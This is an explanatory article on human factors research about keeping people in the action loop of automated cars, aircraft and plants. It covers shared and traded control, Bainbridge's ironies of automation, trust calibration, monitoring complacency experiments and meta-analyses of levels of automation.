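# Keeping people in the action loop of highly automated systems

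## What it means to keep a person in the action loop

Automation is the use of a machine, usually a computer, to do something a person used to do. It is rarely complete in safety-critical work. Cars, airliners, power stations and operating theatres contain machines that can do most of a task most of the time, and designers have to decide what the person does meanwhile. They can let the person keep carrying out part of each action, make the person a supervisor who watches the machine and steps in when it fails, or remove the person altogether. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with technical systems, have argued over this choice for about half a century, and most of their terms apply to the everyday task of keeping a car in its lane round a bend.

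A driver who steers by hand sees the curve tighten, decides how far to turn the wheel, turns it, and feels through the wheel and the seat how the car responds. That response prompts the next small correction. The action loop is this repeating cycle of perceiving a situation, choosing an action, carrying it out, and seeing or feeling the result.

A car can also have a camera that finds the lane markings and a motor that pushes the steering wheel towards the angle that would keep the car in the middle of the lane. The driver keeps hold of the wheel. On most bends the push suits the driver, who barely notices it. If the camera mistakes a seam in the tarmac for a lane marking, the driver feels the wheel pull the wrong way and can resist. This is shared control, because the driver and the machine steer at the same time and both shape each action. Engineers call it haptic shared control because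 the machine works through the wheel that the driver is holding.

In a third car the machine steers and controls the speed, but the driver stays responsible and must watch the road and take the wheel if something goes wrong. SAE International, an engineering body, classes this as Level 2, or partial driving automation. It is a form of supervisory control, in which the machine acts while the person watches, adjusts settings and intervenes when needed. In the fourth car nobody drives, and any passengers are not responsible for noticing if the machine misreads the bend.

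### Sharing control and trading it

The distinction between these arrangements comes from research on undersea vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how an operator could control a submerged vehicle's arms and sensors with a computer's help. For instance, an operator might set an arm to unscrew a nut, watch it work, and take over if it slipped. Sheridan and Verplank called it sharing control when the person and computer work on the same task at the same time, and trading control when they work on it at different times. The supervised car on the bend is an example of traded control, even if the driver takes the wheel only once in a hundred journeys.

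Researchers disagree about what counts as shared control. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) includes power steering, which extends the driver's strength, and lane-keeping torque, which relieves the driver of effort. It also includes dividing the work so that the driver steers and the computer controls the speed. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, prefer a stricter definition, under which person and machine must act together in one cycle of perceiving and acting, on a task that either could do alone under the right conditions. A collision warning does not qualify because it only advises. Nor do the computers that stabilise an aerodynamically unstable fighter, since no pilot could do their work by hand.

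The stricter definition is more useful because it identifies when a person contributes to every action the machine takes. It also shows that the labels apply to individual functions rather than whole vehicles. A driver with a guided steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, which keeps the distance to the car ahead, shares control of the steering and trades control of the speed. If a pedal that pushes back against the foot replaces the cruise control, the driver shares control of both. The machine can also start a trade, as when emergency braking takes control from a driver who has not pressed a button.

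Advocates of haptic shared control say its main benefit, more than better steering, is that drivers stay able to catch the machine's errors when it suddenly reaches its limits. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink have debated this claim in lectures for ten years.

### Four stages at which a machine can help

Sharing and trading describe who works when, but not which parts of the work the machine does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave designers a framework for deciding that in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. Their reason was that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it. Their model has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. On the bend, a night-vision camera gathers information, a display analyses it by predicting when the car will cross the line, a computer chooses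 a steering angle, and a motor carries out the choice by turning the wheel.

Inagaki describes how much a machine does at each of the four stages with a ten-step scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. At step 1 the person gets no help. At step 4 the computer suggests a single action, and at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At step 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. From step 7 upwards the computer acts first and the person learns of it afterwards, if at all; at step 10 it ignores the person entirely. A system can be high on the scale at one stage and low at another, so its degree of automation depends on both how many stages the machine covers and how much it does at each.

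Airliners automate some functions much more than others. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the sensors may detect it at once, but the computer filters what the crew hears by holding back the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet. The collision-avoidance system goes further and chooses an escape manoeuvre, which it announces as "climb, climb, climb". The pilots must then fly the manoeuvre themselves, starting within five seconds, but may disregard it if they are sure it is wrong.

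Inagaki suspects that aircraft designers have been too reluctant to automate the last stage. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded to a ground-proximity warning by climbing immediately at maximum thrust. They did not retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki judges that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. The pilots had recognised the danger and chosen the right manoeuvre, but they made an error in carrying it out. Anyone who argues for keeping people's hands on the controls has to account for cases like this.

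### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong when an operator becomes a supervisor. It mainly covers the control rooms of process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Her argument starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the operator's work. The designer automates the tasks that designers know how to automate and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of others, perhaps with no planned support. The operator also has a new job, which is to monitor the machine and take over or call for help when it fails.

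Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and quickly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the judgement of how much to correct and when. An expert who has spent a long time only watching may therefore perform like a novice when taking over, and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction they just made. Since a takeover usually comes when something has already gone wrong, the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

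It also requires an understanding of the plant, which people develop by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Even an operator who understands the plant needs to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would sometimes come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before taking charge, but a supervisor who must act at once doesn't have that time.

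Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. More fundamentally, Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because it makes better and faster decisions than the operator, who then has no way of checking them in real time.

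She proposed changes to automated plants rather than a return to manual control. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. To maintain manual skills, she suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice if managers found that idea laughable. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Her final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

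*Ironies of Automation* bases its argument on other researchers' studies, some of which complicate it. In one study Bainbridge cites, control of a single loop was better by hand, but control in a cockpit simulator, a busier setting, was better with an autopilot. She also acknowledges that manual operators notice trouble mostly in the variables they are handling and may miss it elsewhere.

The evidence on fading skill is limited, given how much the argument relies on it. De Winter and colleagues found few experiments that test whether automation itself erodes skill. Older laboratory work on practice suggests that people retain tracking skills well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. In one such experiment, people had to keep a model aeroplane level and on target. After a break of one to two years, they did worse for about the first fifteen minutes. Such a loss, though modest when there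 is time to recover, is serious for a driver who has only a few seconds to respond.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether a supervisor is watching when the machine fails depends partly on trust. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as a person's attitude that the machine will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Reliance is behaviour, and it can differ from trust. A driver may trust the lane-keeping system but leave it off because the journey is short, or doubt it but switch it on because of tiredness. Trust matters most when a machine is too complex for its user to understand fully, because trust then takes the place of direct observation.

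People can rely on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before running aground. Researchers call this misuse, or overreliance, which means leaving to the machine what it cannot reliably do, often by not checking it. The opposite error is disuse. Lee and See give the example of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

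Calibrated trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See also distinguish the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes when the machine's capability changes, so a driver who trusts a car as much in roadworks as on an empty motorway has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. A driver with high specificity might trust the speed control but not the steering, or trust both until fog comes down.

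A good average record is therefore a poor guide to whether someone should be watching now. To calibrate their trust, supervisors need evidence of how the machine performs in current conditions, and they get little of it while everything goes well. A driver holding a steering wheel that the automation helps turn gets some evidence at every bend, though whether drivers learn from it is a separate question.

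### The automation conundrum

*A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018) presents a more general form of Bainbridge's worry about successful automation. Endsley calls it the automation conundrum, and it is part of a model she published in 2017. The more automation designers add to a system, and the more reliable and robust they make it, the less likely its overseers are to know what they need to know and to take over successfully.

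Keeping a person in the action loop depends on situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Endsley traces its loss to several causes. People pay less attention to automation as they come to trust it, sometimes by choice, and experiments have found that they check a reliable machine less. Automation can also change or remove the feedback that used to inform the operator. And people process events differently when they watch passively than when they are engaged in the task. Losing situation awareness leads to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people are slow to notice that something is wrong, then slow to work out what is happening and take control.

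In their review of experiments on automated driving, de Winter and colleagues noted that automation sometimes improved drivers' situation awareness, which can happen when drivers have a reason to stay attentive. These drivers probably had more attention for the road because they were free of the manual work.

The conundrum also does not show that better automation makes a system more dangerous. The danger lies in relying on an overseer who has become less alert because the machine rarely fails. If a machine fails *f* times an hour and its overseer misses a fraction *m* of the failures, the rate of uncaught failures is *f* × *m*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a machine fails once in 100 hours and its overseer misses one failure in ten. One failure then goes uncaught every 1,000 hours. Engineers improve the machine until it fails once in 10,000 hours, but the overseer, now bored, misses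 nine failures in ten. One failure now goes uncaught about every 11,000 hours, which is still far better than before. But a designer who assumed that the overseer would stay as alert as ever would have predicted one every 100,000 hours, underestimating the rate of uncaught failures by a factor of nine.

Endsley's design guidelines are meant to slow that wear. Designers should clearly display the information an overseer needs, and make the automation's state, its mode and the limits of its competence stand out. They should also help the overseer handle changes of mode, especially an unexpected return to manual control. The overseer should be able to tell what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, as well as whether it is getting good data and working within the conditions its engineers programmed it for. Endsley also asks designers to consider how much of each function to automate,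 whether that amount should change during the work, and how detailed the person's commands should be, from direct manual control to setting goals.

Most advice on displays makes monitoring easier but gives operators no reason to do it. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that an operator will not look at a display if the computer behind it almost never fails. Changing how much the machine does and what it leaves to the person addresses the cause more directly.

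### Approving, watching and acting

A "human in the loop" can be someone who approves what the machine proposes, watches what it does, or does part of the work. In a lane change, for example, one driver might press a button to accept the car's suggestion, another might watch the car move over, and a third might turn the wheel. All three are in the loop by some definition, but they will not be equally ready to act if the car fails to detect a motorcycle.

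Official wording can leave the same gap. A 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, bars automated systems from removing the user from the command role, because the user is responsible for the task and automation can fail. A system whose user only approves its actions could arguably satisfy that rule. The same standard also permits automation only where it improves performance without reducing human involvement. This requirement is much stricter, and a car that steers itself while the driver watches would probably not meet it.

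People who only approve a system's decisions can have little involvement in them. Bainbridge argued that people who follow a computer's advice react more slowly and less fluently than people who work out the sequence of actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking. She saw no reason to have an operator merely pass along instructions if a more reliable device could do it. Her objection also applies to some hands-on work, such as flying a climb selected by the collision-avoidance system, where the pilot carries out the action but does little of the deciding.

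The design question is which part of the loop a person must keep in order to notice a failure and correct it. Perceiving may be enough, in which case good displays and a camera that checks the driver's eyes would do, and the driver's hands could rest. The person may also need to choose, so a driver could leave the steering to the motor but would have to keep deciding about lanes and speed. Or the person may need to carry out the action, because only someone with hands on the wheel feels an error early and has the practice to correct it. A designer who accepts this last answer also accepts the mistakes people make when they work the controls by hand, such as leaving the speed brakes extended at Cali.

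## Monitoring experiments: reliability, trust and missed failures

If perceiving is enough, a person who can see all the gauges should notice when the machine misses a fault. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with a flight simulation on a desktop computer. Forty people worked through four half-hour sessions, doing two tasks by hand. In tracking, they kept correcting a marker that drifted off its target, and in fuel management, they switched pumps on and off to keep the tanks balanced. The computer watched the engine for malfunctions but missed some, which the participants had to catch.

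Reliability here meant the percentage of malfunctions that the computer detected. For some participants it stayed either high or low, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. After about twenty minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching far fewer of the malfunctions the computer missed than participants with varying reliability.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a collection of papers from a US Navy research programme, reports the size of the drop. Participants who did the engine task by hand found more than 75% of the malfunctions. When the computer did the task session after session, participants found only about 32% of the malfunctions it missed. Experienced pilots' detection rate fell from about 70% to about 55%. The researchers describe this as the same pattern, but the pilots' drop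 was much smaller and only eight pilots took part.

Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that steady reliability had made people complacent. Plausibly, when a machine behaves the same way for twenty minutes, people decide how much checking it needs and stop reconsidering, whereas they keep reassessing a machine that gets worse every so often. High reliability can't be the whole explanation, because the steady condition included automation that was consistently poor.

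The effect also appeared only when other tasks competed for attention. When watching the engine was the only task, people caught the computer's misses very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. So they could read the gauges and recognize a malfunction, but when they had other work to do, they were probably looking elsewhere. This complicates the simple argument for keeping people's hands on the controls, because participants were doing two other tasks themselves throughout, and that work seems to have drawn their attention away from the one they had left to the computer. A driver who steers but leaves the speed to cruise control may be in a similar position.

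### Handing the task back for ten minutes

One remedy is to return the automated task to the person now and then. This is a form of adaptive automation, in which the division of work between person and machine changes during operation and the machine may start the change itself. The trigger can be an outside event, such as the arrival of a hostile aircraft, or a drop in the person's measured performance. It can also be a physiological sign of overload, or a model's prediction that performance will soon drop.

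Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that a short return to manual work improved people's monitoring afterwards. An earlier account of the same design, in the collection that Morrison edited, gives the figures. Eighteen non-pilots did three half-hour sessions, divided into ten-minute blocks. In the first forty minutes, they caught only about 35% of the computer's misses. In the fifth block, everyone in one group took over the engine task, while in a second group only people whose detection had fallen short of a set standard did so. A control group never got the task back. Once the computer resumed, the first two groups caught about 62% of its misses on average. The control group caught roughly 30% in the block straight after the change.

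When participants did the engine task by hand, they only had to watch lights and dials and press a button when one of them went wrong. For ten minutes they had to notice malfunctions without the computer's help, and that seems to have changed how they watched afterwards. A fresh reminder of what malfunctions look like might have had the same effect. Either way, the improvement can't have come from feeling the machine's errors through a control, as a driver does with a guided steering wheel.

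The benefit faded over the remaining forty minutes. In a further experiment, people took the engine task back twice, in the fifth block and again in the eighth, and detection improved after the returns. The researchers suggested that repeated returns might prevent the decline indefinitely, and that designers could set the interval according to the detection rate they needed. Two returns in two hours are weak evidence that the decline can be prevented indefinitely. Even if the benefit lasted, a person who worked by hand for ten minutes after every twenty minutes of automation would be doing the job a third of the time and, at a detection rate of 62%, would still miss more than a third of the failures.

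Switching can have drawbacks too, though the evidence is mixed. Hilburn and colleagues, in another paper that Morrison collected, summarised five experiments with the same simulator. In one, 24 people did all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, then had one task automated for ten minutes, then did everything by hand again. They did no worse after the automated period than before it.

In another experiment the automation took over the tracking task for two minutes at a time, with between three and ten switches in a twenty-minute session. In half the sessions the participants decided when to switch. In the other half the computer followed a pattern that another participant had chosen, so that the number and timing of the switches matched. Performance got worse as the number of switches rose, though this may be partly because people who were struggling asked for help more often. A preliminary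 analysis found that switching slightly impaired performance under both arrangements, but less so when people made the switches themselves.

That favours leaving the choice to the operator, but tired operators may choose badly. Harris, Hancock and Arthur, also in Morrison's collection, gave people two periods in which automation was optional. In the first period, the people who were managing their fuel worst used it more often. In the second, when fatigue had probably set in, the people who were managing their fuel worst used it infrequently. It is also a problem if operators must ask for a task back, because someone who has stopped checking a machine has no particular reason to ask.

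### Trust minus self-confidence

In the monitoring experiments, the experimenters decided who did the engine task, but operators of real plants often decide for themselves. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) studied that decision in four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe an early study in which operators ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to manual or automatic. The operators rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial. Their trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when a pump went wrong, on trials 26 and 40. Lee found that a fault's effect on trust was spread over several trials.

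Lee predicted operators' use of the automation from their trust in it and their self-confidence, meaning how well they thought they could run the plant by hand. A statistical model that followed both over time and allowed for each person's bias accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. Roughly, operators chose automatic control when they trusted the machine more than themselves. Because of individual bias, two people with the same ratings could behave differently. Parasuraman and Riley, in a review of how people use automation, thought that large individual differences made that use difficult to predict.

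Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned the idea into equations:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n − 1) + s × A(n) + ε

C(n) = (1 − s) × C(n − 1) + s × M(n) + ε

T is the operator's trust and C is their self-confidence at step n. A is their current belief about how capable the automation is, and M is their current belief about how capable they are at manual control. The number s, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly trust and self-confidence follow these beliefs, and ε is a random fluctuation that differs between the two equations. The preference for automation is T − C. Operators switch to automatic control when this preference rises above a threshold θ, and back to manual when it falls below −θ.

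Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator has trust of 0.8 and steady self-confidence of 0.6, that s and θ are both 0.1, and that there are no random fluctuations. The automation deteriorates, and the operator's belief in its capability drops at once to 0.3. Trust falls only to 0.75 at the next step. The operator takes over when trust goes below 0.5, which happens at the ninth step. Someone who has already recognised that the machine is doing badly may therefore keep using it for a while.

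An operator may also have no evidence about the capability of a machine that is switched off. Gao and Lee contrast an air traffic controller's radar, which the controller can watch even without accepting its information, with a photocopier's automatic sorter, which people can judge only by using it. In their model, when an operator stops using a machine like the sorter, the belief about its capability drifts back to the operator's initial belief. This kind of traded control makes it hard for an operator who distrusts the machine to discover that it has improved.

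Operators can also keep manual control for too long. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances made manual control difficult, very few switched to automatic, and the rest continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure. Engaging the automation took no more keystrokes than a manual command, so the effort of switching does not explain their choice. The difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves could explain it only if, while the plant was going wrong, they stayed confident in themselves or lost trust in the automation as well.

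A sense of responsibility may partly explain why an operator in trouble might keep hold of the controls. Lee and See describe a version of the plant in which some operators thought they were handing a pump to a colleague, when the same automatic controller actually ran it. Trust was more closely tied to the decision to delegate when operators knew they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that people feel the final responsibility is theirs when their partner is a machine, but shared when it is another person.

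### When reliability changes

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation from a computer lowered people's trust in it by more than a right one raised it. Over 40 trials, 75 people studied a series of pictures and then picked out the ones they had seen, with the computer's advice. The advice was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and people rated their trust after every trial. They partly judged the computer by how things turned out for them. Wrong advice lowered trust more if the person's final answer was also wrong, and correct advice raised it more if the person had first got the answer wrong alone.

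More recently, researchers at Dalhousie University in Canada tested what happens when automation steadily improves. In an online experiment, 98 people judged whether pictures contained more blue or orange squares. The split was 51 to 49 and each picture appeared for only 1.2 seconds, so people had good reason to want the computer's recommendation. The recommendations' accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points for one group, and fell from 100% to 50% in the same steps for the other. Everyone knew that accuracy might fluctuate, and rated their trust every ten trials.

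Trust fell both in the group whose computer was deteriorating and in the group whose computer was improving. In a second experiment, the computer's reliability started at 70% and rose to 100%, and this time trust increased. The researchers advise people to start using automation only when it is reliable enough, because trust is hard to recover after a bad start.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem because participants never learned whether their answers, or the computer's, were correct. They could check the recommendation only against their own impression of a picture that was almost evenly split. Someone who is right little more than half the time will disagree with a perfect adviser nearly half the time, and may blame the adviser. Supervisors outside the laboratory sometimes get clearer feedback. Reliability also had more influence on trust among participants who were more confident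 in their own ability, which fits the idea that people use their own judgement to assess the computer's.

Low trust after a bad start is harmful if it leads people to reject a good machine, but it may be useful to a designer who wants someone to keep checking. In the last of his pasteurisation experiments, Lee found that operators monitored automation more frequently when they distrusted it. *Operators' Monitoring Patterns and Fault Recovery in the Supervisory Control*, a study of the same kind of plant, linked how operators monitored the plant during normal running to how well they coped with faults.

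### Complacency and the use of attention

"Complacency" sounds like a reproach, and the participants in the flight simulation have a decent defence. They had three tasks and limited attention. Tracking errors can start to build up as soon as someone looks away, while the engine needs nothing most of the time. A look at the gauges is worthwhile only if

q × L > c

where q is the chance of finding a malfunction that the computer has missed, L is the loss that catching it would prevent, and c is the harm to the other tasks in the meantime. A more reliable computer makes q smaller, so a sensible person looks less often and will sometimes miss a malfunction. To call that overreliance, one has to know how often the person should have looked, and a detection rate alone can't settle that.

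Freeing people's attention also helped them somewhat with their other tasks. In the first experiment that Hilburn and colleagues summarised, people did about a quarter of a standard deviation better on tracking and fuel management when the computer took over the engine task.

But the defence doesn't fit all the results. People who were weighing up q would check steadily poor automation more than automation that was poor only half the time. Yet detection was worse when reliability was steady, even though that condition included the steadily poor automation. The ten-minute return is harder still to explain. People detected malfunctions much better during it while still doing the tracking and fuel tasks by hand, so they evidently had attention to spare. They then kept some of the improvement after the computer resumed, although its reliability had not changed. It is hard to see why a detection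 rate of 35% was sensible in the fourth block if around 60% was sensible in the sixth.

Perhaps they learned from the manual spell how often malfunctions occurred, which they had no good way of knowing while the computer handled most malfunctions. If so, they had been checking too little because they lacked information, not necessarily because they were careless.

Even if some operators were at fault, blame would be a poor guide to design. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. It also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or fail to act because the aid has not prompted them. According to the review, attention is central to both problems. Telling people to watch more carefully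 is therefore a weak safeguard, whether they are supervising an engine display or a car that steers itself. The ten-minute return to manual control worked better because it changed what people had to do.

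## How much of a task to automate: laboratory and nuclear control room tests

One way to keep an operator alert to an automated task is to hand the whole task back for ten minutes. Another is to automate only part of it, in which case the designer must decide which parts the operator keeps. Endsley and Kiris ran an early experiment on this in 1995, and *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) drew on it.

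Endsley and Kiris asked students to make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that reasons from rules supplied by specialists. The students made every decision in one condition, and the system made every decision in another. In three intermediate conditions, the system recommended a choice, acted if the student agreed, or acted unless the student objected. Then the system failed and the students had to decide unaided.

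Students who had handed over more of the decision took longer to decide after the failure, and slow decisions were associated with poor situation awareness. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm than full automation. The students had no other task, so competing work can't explain their slow decisions, although it mattered a great deal in the flight simulation. Endsley and Kiris attribute the problem mainly to a shift from active to passive thinking. The task consisted of choosing between options and involved hardly any manual skill that students could lose, so the result applies to decision-making.

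### Keeping the person acting

Kaber and Endsley thought designers had been giving operators roles that people are bad at, such as supervising a computer or waiting for something to go wrong. One of their examples was a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a failing engine without the pilot realising. When the autopilot gave out, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet towards the Pacific before the crew regained control.

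Kaber and Endsley's remedy was to split control into monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it, and to give each function to the person, the computer or both. These four functions are largely similar to the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. Kaber and Endsley defined ten combinations, from manual control to full automation, and tested them on thirty students.

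The students watched coloured boxes move at different speeds towards a deadline in the middle of a screen. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for every box that reached the deadline. They couldn't eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation cut out three times, at random, and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the screen three times and asked the student what was going on.

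The most useful comparison is between two levels that Kaber and Endsley called action support and batch processing. At both levels, the student worked out the strategy and picked the boxes. With action support, the student and the computer shared the job of eliminating them, one at a time. With batch processing, the student queued the boxes and the computer eliminated them. Students eliminated considerably more boxes at either level than they did by hand. After a failure, though, students who had used batch processing took longer to regain control and eliminated fewer boxes in the minute of manual work.

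This is about as close as the laboratory work comes to testing whether carrying out the action helps, because the student made the choices in both cases. But the timing also differed. A student who fills a queue is choosing for later, and Kaber and Endsley thought that queuing had drawn attention to future boxes and away from the failure in front of the student. The benefit may have come from acting in the present and seeing the result of each choice at once, rather than from the manual work itself. The sample was also small, with thirty students and ten levels giving an average of six failure trials per level.

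Situation awareness followed a different pattern from recovery. Students understood their tasks best at the levels where they did not have to select the strategy, including full automation, perhaps because they had more time to look at the screen. Yet at one of those levels, which also involved queuing, they recovered badly. This suggests that perceiving the situation is not enough, and that a good score on an awareness questionnaire does not prove an operator is ready to take over.

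Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, went on to combine intermediate levels with automation that periodically hands work back to the person. A doctoral dissertation on the same combination, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, had thirty people do a control task while also watching a gauge. The share of time the automation was on ranged from none to all. Performance on the main task and situation awareness depended much more on how much of the task the automation did than on how long it was on. The time it was on mainly affected workload and how well people watched the gauge. So a designer who is worried about the main task should probably decide what the automation leaves to the person before deciding how often to switch it off.

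Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared automating a whole attack with leaving the last step to the pilot. Twelve pilots flew a simulator in which they followed a path, monitored five lights and four gauges, and attacked ground targets. In one condition, the computer found each target, identified it and fired. In another, it did everything except fire, and the pilot had to confirm the target and the weapon before firing. The pilots reacted faster to the lights and gauges when they fired the weapon themselves, although they had more to do. Hancock had suspected that being responsible for a weapon they did not control would strain pilots.

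The pilots who released the weapon also had to check it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of carrying out an action from that of approving it. Each automated run lasted only six minutes and had six targets. The faster reactions were to the lights and gauges, which the pilots monitored manually throughout. The computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target of each automated run, but a quick response to a gauge doesn't show that a pilot would have caught that error.

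### Eighteen experiments and the lumberjack effect

Experiments this small often disagree. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on different degrees of automation, which most of them had published in 2014. They had looked for evidence that a higher degree of automation improves performance and lowers workload while the machine works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They named this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the trees are, the harder they fall.

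The meta-analysis first ranked the designs within each experiment by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom. One design ranked above another if its machine did more at the same stage, took on a later stage, or covered more stages. These rules cannot rank every pair. For example, a steering wheel that nudges the driver does a little at a late stage, while a display that does all the analysis does a lot at an early stage, so neither ranks higher. None of the 18 experiments compared designs like these, so the meta-analysis cannot show whether haptic shared control is better than a very good display.

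The original papers rarely gave the size of an effect, so the researchers ranked the results as well. If two designs differed significantly on some measure, the design with the higher score got the higher rank; if they did not, they tied. Kendall's tau then measures how far the two rankings agree:

τ = (C − D) / √(P × Q)

C is the number of pairs in which the more automated design scored higher, and D is the number in which it scored lower. P is the number of pairs that differ in degree of automation, and Q is the number that differ in score. Tau runs from −1 to 1. If an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform best with the highest and equally well with the other two, there are three pairs. C is 2, D is 0, P is 3 and Q is 2, so tau is 2/√6, or about .82.

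This method counts a small but statistically significant difference as much as a huge one, and it counts a real difference that a small experiment failed to detect as a tie. Tau also doesn't measure how large the differences are in seconds or errors.

The average tau was .509 for routine performance (16 experiments), −.337 for return-to-manual performance (nine experiments) and −.294 for situation awareness (eleven experiments). The benefit to routine performance is hard to doubt, but the declines in the other two measures are less certain, partly because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. The return-to-manual result had a p-value of .03, which would be about .06 in an ordinary two-tailed test. For situation awareness, the two-tailed p-value would be about .10.

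Results also varied a lot across the nine experiments. Return-to-manual performance got worse with more automation in five, showed practically no trend in three, and improved in one. One of the three was the experiment with the coloured boxes, published in a journal as *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Its tau for return-to-manual performance was .025 because the two levels that slowed recovery were the third and eighth of ten, which did not produce a steady trend. The average therefore does not show the finding that bears most directly on carrying out actions.

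The meta-analysis also did not support the rule that medium automation is best, which some readers had taken from Endsley and Kiris. Each increase in automation, even from a low level, seemed to bring both some benefit and some added risk. The researchers found no sign that this trade-off depended on the participants' expertise, the number of tasks or the quality of the displays, but they had so few experiments that they could easily have missed such an effect.

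### The boundary between analysing and choosing

The trade-off was much stronger in six experiments that each included two kinds of design. In the first kind, the machine gathered or analysed information and the person chose what to do. In the second, the machine chose, and in some designs also acted. In a hospital, software that flags abnormal symptoms or suggests a diagnosis would be the first kind. Software that recommends a treatment would be the second, as would a pump that delivers a drug by itself. The average tau for these six experiments was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance.

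The researchers explained this with an old finding about memory, that people remember what they produce themselves better than what they read. An operator who has been choosing actions has had to think about the state of the system, which helps when the automation breaks down. This explanation is sensible and agrees with what Endsley and Kiris believed.

The figure of −.90 deserves less confidence than its size suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, with taus of −.816 and −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The boundary was examined in a follow-up analysis, after the main results were in. It may still be right, but designers who use it are relying on two experiments.

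The boundary shows very little about whether carrying out actions matters. It separates people who choose actions from people who do not, and the second group includes both people whose machines only recommend actions and people whose machines also act. A direct test would compare people who choose an action and leave the machine to perform it with people who choose it and perform it themselves. Action support and batch processing come close to that comparison, but these six experiments do not. The meta-analysis still advised keeping operators involved in both selecting and implementing actions wherever a return to manual control is a serious concern, though the evidence is better for involving them in selecting actions than in implementing them.

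The boundary also does not support designs in which the operator manually carries out actions the computer has chosen, such as the climbs that a collision-avoidance system orders.

### When the routine benefit outweighs the risk

Even if the lumberjack effect is real, it does not tell a designer where to stop. That depends on how often the machine fails and how much a failure costs. The value of a design per hour can be written as

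V = b − p × c

where b is its benefit over manual control while it works, p is the chance that it fails in a given hour, and c is the average cost of a failure after the person has tried to recover.

The following figures are made up. One design analyses information and leaves the choice to the operator, and its routine benefit is 40 an hour. Another chooses and acts by itself, and its benefit is 100. With either design, a failure that nobody recovers from costs 40,000. Operators who have been choosing actions fail to recover 5% of the time, so their average failure costs 2,000. Operators who have only been watching fail to recover 80% of the time, which makes their average failure cost 32,000. If both machines fail equally often, the designs are worth the same when

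p = (100 − 40) / (32,000 − 2,000) = 0.002

or one failure in 500 hours. The machine has to get through 99.8% of its hours without failing before it makes sense to let it choose.

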